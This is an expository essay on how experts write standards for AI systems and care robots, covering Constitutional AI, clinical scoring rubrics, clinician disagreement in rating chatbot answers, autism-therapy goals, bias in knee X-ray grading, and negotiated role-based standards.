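An expert can give a language model standards in ordinary language. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a short list of principles to train a model to be less harmful. The model wrote an answer, criticised it in light of a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the researchers used these choices to train a scorer for reinforcement learning. People still provided the comparisons that taught the model to be helpful.

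Written principles make the standard easier to inspect than thousands of separate human judgements do. But how a model interprets the principles depends on what it learned from human text. "Choose the reply that best helps the client recover" doesn't specify whether to reassure the client who asks about her stove. A model trained mostly on comforting replies may interpret the principle as requiring reassurance.

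A scoring guide is more specific. A talk therapist might write one that adds 3 points if a reply helps a client with obsessive-compulsive disorder tolerate uncertainty, and subtracts 5 if it reassures her that her house is safe. TherapyGym used this kind of guide as its reward.

Writing guides at this level of detail takes a lot of work. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each. Criteria for one conversation may not suit another, so they are easier to use for testing a model than for guiding it in new cases. To train a model on new conversations, developers would need more criteria or a program to write them, and that program would introduce further assumptions about good care.

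### What experts leave out

Rules can be brittle. The five-second rule would stop the arm support from helping a patient whose hand was about to knock over a cup of hot tea. The physiotherapist would surely make an exception, but she may not have thought of it when she wrote the rule, and each exception she adds may need further exceptions.

Guo, Wang and colleagues argue for learning norms from demonstrations in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*. If a norm is taught through a hand-made reward, someone has to choose exact numbers for obeying and breaking it, and the right numbers may depend on the context. With ten guests at a party, each of whom may or may not want a drink, there are 1,024 possible combinations of needs.

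Guo and colleagues' program learns a separate reward function for each norm and a rule for deciding which norms matter at the moment. In one simulation, a robot waiter had to serve guests who wanted something and avoid the others on its way to the kitchen. After training on 500 demonstrations by a simulated expert, it behaved much like the expert. But the researchers had decided in advance how many reward functions to use and which features of the situation those functions could depend on. They also assumed that the expert obeyed the norms.

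People know more norms than they readily state. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library and a restaurant. They had up to a minute per picture to list what one is supposed to do there, or what one isn't allowed to do. On average, they listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms for each place, and agreement fell quickly after the most common answers. When another 100 people saw the most common answers about what one is supposed to do, nearly everyone recognised them as applying.

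This suggests showing the physiotherapist situations and possible actions as well as asking her for rules. The norms she gives for one exercise may not carry over to another. In the first study, 70 of the 80 most common answers about what to do appeared for only one of the eight places, as did 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions.

Malle and colleagues conclude that writing out every norm may be too cumbersome and that learning from observation alone is misleading. They propose collecting a starting set of norms from the community where the robot will work, then refining it through feedback on the robot's proposed actions, first in simulation and later in use. For a robot nurse, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals, because the community's expectations may be incomplete.

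A hybrid arm-support robot might learn from recordings how to guide a forearm smoothly, which is hard to describe in words. A written rule could set the minimum wait before the robot helps, and a physiotherapist could correct the robot when the rule didn't suit a patient. If she repeatedly allowed earlier help for patients with painful shoulders, the robot could propose a written exception for her to approve, but only if it had data on which patients had shoulder pain.

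## What if experts disagree or the accepted theory is wrong?

A physiotherapist who writes rules for the arm support relies on her belief that unaided practice strengthens a weak arm, which a trial could test. She also relies on her view that a stronger arm is worth months of tiring exercise. An 80-year-old patient who wants to cook again soon might prefer to learn to manage with his good hand, and no trial could prove him wrong. A *domain theory*, a field's knowledge of what works and why, usually comes with views like hers about what is worth achieving. People openly dispute what therapy for autistic children should achieve.

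### Eye contact as a goal

Supporters of behavioural methods point to what children gain from them. A child who can't ask for a drink may scream or hit himself instead. A therapist can teach him to ask in small steps, rewarding each one, and count his correct responses to tell whether the method is working. *Beyond the Session* (Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues, 2023) lists communicating effectively and unlearning self-injury among the reasons why neurodivergent children, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, start therapy. It adds that these children often benefit from learning to adapt because society often expects typical behaviour. On this view, eye contact is a useful skill, since teachers and classmates tend to take it as a sign of interest.

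Studies with robots suggest that such behaviour can change within a few months. Elbeleidy and colleagues cite a 12-week study in which autistic children learned social skills from an adult. When a NAO robot joined some of the activities, the children spoke more and made eye contact with the adult more often and for longer. The trial of pivotal response treatment, a stricter test, found no significant difference from standard care in the proportion of children who responded.

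Many autistic people and some researchers object to making eye contact a goal of therapy, even when the therapy works. *Neurodiversity* is the view that neurological differences deserve respect, like other differences between people. According to Elbeleidy and colleagues, medicine has often treated these differences as illnesses to cure, and society has required people to change their behaviour to fit in. The neurodiversity movement, which owes much to autistic self-advocates, asks society to accept and support them instead. From this perspective, a child who looks away has a problem mainly because other people think he is being rude. Critics add that eye contact can be uncomfortable, that some children listen better while looking at the floor, and that looking typical all day is tiring. Therapy that rewards eye contact may therefore teach a child to hide his discomfort for other people's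 convenience.

Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers could measure whether eye contact training helps children make friends and whether it distresses them. But if it did both, the data would not settle whether a child should learn to make eye contact or his classmates should learn to accept that he doesn't.

Using eye contact as a robot's measure of success means taking a side in this dispute. Suppose a robot gives a session one point for each second of eye contact. One child gets nine out of ten questions right while looking at the floor, and another gets three right while looking at the robot. The robot would rate the second child's session higher. If it learned to hold back praise until a child looked up, it would teach the first child that a correct answer isn't enough.

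Rewarding eye contact would also make it a worse measure of engagement. Elbeleidy and colleagues suggest that autistic children make more eye contact around robots because they are more engaged, but a child who has learned to look up for praise may be no more engaged than before.

The robot could instead count how often the child gets his message across, whether by speech, gesture or a tablet. Choosing that measure is also a value judgement, but people on both sides could accept it. Some skills that look similar to eye contact are also easier to defend. For example, a child who learns to follow a pointing finger can find out what someone is talking about without looking them in the eye.

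### How often clinicians agree

Clinicians who share a goal, such as preventing suicide, can still disagree about what a good response looks like. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped the company change how its chatbot responds to people in distress. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the model's. When clinicians judged whether an answer was desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

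How good that agreement is depends on how often the clinicians would agree by chance. If two clinicians each call half of the answers desirable, chance agreement is 50%, and 74% is about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If each calls 80% of the answers desirable, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, and 74% is less than a fifth of the way to perfect agreement. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't report how often the clinicians chose each label.

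The company also scored its models automatically against its own written guidelines. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the new version of GPT-5 complied 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. A model can match a written guide more often than clinicians match one another, because the guide gives a single answer to questions on which clinicians disagree. The clinicians' ratings support the claim of improvement, since they found 39–52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But the 92% figure measures compliance with OpenAI's guide, parts of which some clinicians would probably dispute.

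In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why experts disagree. After a 90-minute session to practise using the scales, three psychiatrists independently rated 360 answers from language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and ADHD. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

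The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the answers made the models' limits clear enough. One psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A particular colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. The average of those two scores is 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right, just as none of the ten therapists waited 3.8 seconds.

In interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried about answers so cold that the person would close the chat and not seek help again. The psychiatrist who had given all the 2s stressed the patient's cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists differed in their principles, so more raters would not remove the disagreement.

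The interviews make this plausible, but three people are too few to show how common each outlook is. The paper is also inconsistent about its scales. It states that 5 is the best score for every quality, but later treats the third psychiatrist's high scores for harm as evidence that this person saw more danger than the others. If 5 is the best score, high scores mean the third psychiatrist saw less danger. The paper also states that the psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, but its figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations.

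Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much higher agreement. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, with three rating each one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, compared with 0.15 on a similar measure for the three psychiatrists in the other study, although the tasks differed too much for an exact comparison.

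A likely reason is the rating form, which had 30 specific items. One item was whether the chatbot asked the user at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. Even so, the three clinicians disagreed on a quarter of their ratings. In the most common disagreement, which was also the most serious, one clinician called the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another saw a high potential for harm.

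All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the form, and they received feedback during the study, so clinicians from outside the company might agree with each other less. Agreement on how to apply a form doesn't show that the form is right. A clinician might think a blunt question about suicide would frighten a particular user away, and still correctly record that the chatbot failed to ask it.

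### Describing a case and judging it

Most of the questions on Spring Health's form are about specific behaviour, and the answers are turned into a verdict by a rule under which one serious failing is enough for the worst rating. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method produces the same verdicts as having people judge a case directly. They recruited 3,373 people online and invented four sets of rules, covering clothes for an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments on a discussion forum. Each set prohibited three features. For example, a dog broke the pet code if it was large, was poorly groomed or looked aggressive.

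The researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code. One group of participants saw only the list of features and marked which were present in each item. The researchers counted a violation if a participant marked any of the three features. Another group saw the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that explained their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled each item.

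Logically, the two methods should give the same result, but descriptions of the items produced more violations than direct judgements did. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15–20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals that people found hardest to agree on. Another group described the features after learning the purpose of the task, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. Their answers still differed from the direct judgements.

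Some of the gap could come from asking three separate questions. If a careless participant wrongly marks each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of dogs with none of the three features will count as violations. But people also marked 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging under a rule, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Suppose a participant is 60% sure that a dog counts as large. If she only has to describe the dog, she will probably call it large. But if she thinks that wrongly banning a dog is three times as bad as wrongly admitting one, she should find a violation only when she is more than 75% sure.

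The difference carried over to models trained on the labels. Models trained on descriptions wrongly predicted violations more often than models trained on direct judgements. Training on descriptions reduced accuracy about as much as discarding 50–95% of the training data.

In the stroke clinic, an engineer might ask reviewers to mark every recording in which the therapist touched the arm before the patient tried to move. She might then treat each mark as a breach of the rule that patients must have a chance to try. Reviewers who knew the rule might excuse some of those touches. Similarly, clinicians who go through Spring Health's form item by item may reach harsher verdicts than if someone just asked them whether a reply was dangerous.

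Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgement as the one a machine should reproduce. That makes sense if the aim is to apply a rule as people do, but people can be too lenient. Reviewers may excuse a therapist because they dislike blaming a colleague, even though the patient still lost a chance to practise. The participants were not clinicians and the codes were invented, so the gap in a real clinic could be larger, smaller or reversed.

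### What the X-ray scale missed

Experts can also agree on a scale that leaves out something important. Doctors commonly grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses a study by Pierson and colleagues (2021), who used a neural network to look for damage the scale does not capture.

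The data came from 4,172 people in the United States who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Black patients reported more pain than other patients, with an average gap of 10.6 points on a standard questionnaire. Adjusting for the X-ray grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points. Earlier researchers had seen similar results and inferred that much of the remaining pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

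Pierson and colleagues trained the network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, without using radiologists' grades. Among 1,295 patients whose X-rays the network had not seen, adjusting for its predictions reduced the gap by 43%, to 6.1 points, compared with 9% when adjusting for the grade.

This suggests that the X-rays contained signs of painful damage that the scale left out, and that these signs were more common in Black patients. The network also predicted pain among patients of the same race, so it was not just detecting race from the image. But networks trained without any Black patients closed only about half as much of the gap as networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

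A network trained to copy the radiologists' grades would have had the same blind spot, however many grades it learned from. This could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. Using the study's measure instead of the grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%.

The researchers could not say which features of the knee the network relied on. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The study did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

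Choosing which outcome to train on can also introduce a new bias. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* mentions another study, which found that a program for allocating health resources may put Black patients at a disadvantage if it uses health costs as a measure. A patient who struggles to get treatment costs less than an equally ill patient who gets it, so a program that predicts costs will underestimate how much care the first patient needs.

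### Standards for a role

Even when experts disagree or their theories may be wrong, someone has to choose a standard for the machine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on them. A therapy robot would have different standards from a general-purpose assistant, and neither would follow an average of everyone's preferences.

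The paper objects to averaging partly because it confuses what people want overall with what they think a particular norm requires. A father may want his son to look people in the eye at a family wedding, yet accept that a therapist should not train him to do so against the boy's wishes. A program that learned only from the father's preferences would miss this second judgement.

For a robot that works with autistic children, the negotiators might include parents, therapists, autistic adults, the manufacturer and, as far as possible, the children. They could agree that the robot will teach a child to ask for things and to refuse them, that it will never withhold praise because the child looked away, and that the child can end a session.

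Such an agreement may be impossible to reach. Three psychiatrists with similar training could not agree on how to score a chatbot's answers, and the parties to the autism dispute have less in common. But the psychiatrists were scoring answers separately, not negotiating rules, and people can accept the same rule for different reasons. A behavioural therapist might want the robot to teach a child to say "stop" because the word replaces screaming, while a critic of behavioural therapy might want it because the word gives the child some control. They might never agree on eye contact, and leaving it out of the robot's goals would give the critic what he wants.

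An agreement can also be unfair. Young children can't negotiate, and a company can afford to send more people to more meetings than a group of parents can. If every party has a veto, those who benefit from current practice can block any change.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours *contractualist* approaches, which look for principles that people in different positions could reasonably accept. This gives more protection to someone who has no say in the agreement, since a rule that a child would have good reason to reject fails even if every adult accepts it. However, an adult still has to judge what the child would have good reason to reject, and that judgement is another normative assumption. The paper presents its arguments as a research agenda and does not aim to settle any of them.

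Relying on patient outcomes requires less negotiation and can expose a mistake that all the parties share. A committee of doctors and patients would probably not have discovered what the knee scale was missing. This approach works best when nearly everyone wants the outcome, as with pain relief. It is less useful for settling the dispute over autism, because researchers could measure eye contact as the outcome and judge the disputed therapy a success. Other outcomes take too long to guide a robot's training, such as whether an adult is glad he had the therapy at age four.

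A robot could also follow each patient's own goals. Elbeleidy and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that therapy works better when its goals are fitted to the individual client, and other research which found the same when therapists and clients agree on the goals. This approach would suit the man who wants to cook with one hand. It is harder with a three-year-old, whose parents usually speak for him. It is also harder with the client who keeps asking whether her stove is off, because she wants reassurance now but also wants to stop needing it. A therapist can explain that getting reassurance makes it harder to stop needing it, but a robot that simply did what she asked would not.

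These approaches can be combined because they settle different questions. The agreed standards for a robot's role could let patients choose most goals within set limits and specify who decides for those who can't. Outcome studies could then test whether the robot's methods achieve those goals. In the stroke clinic, this would mean asking the patient what he wants to be able to do before deciding how many seconds the arm support should wait.
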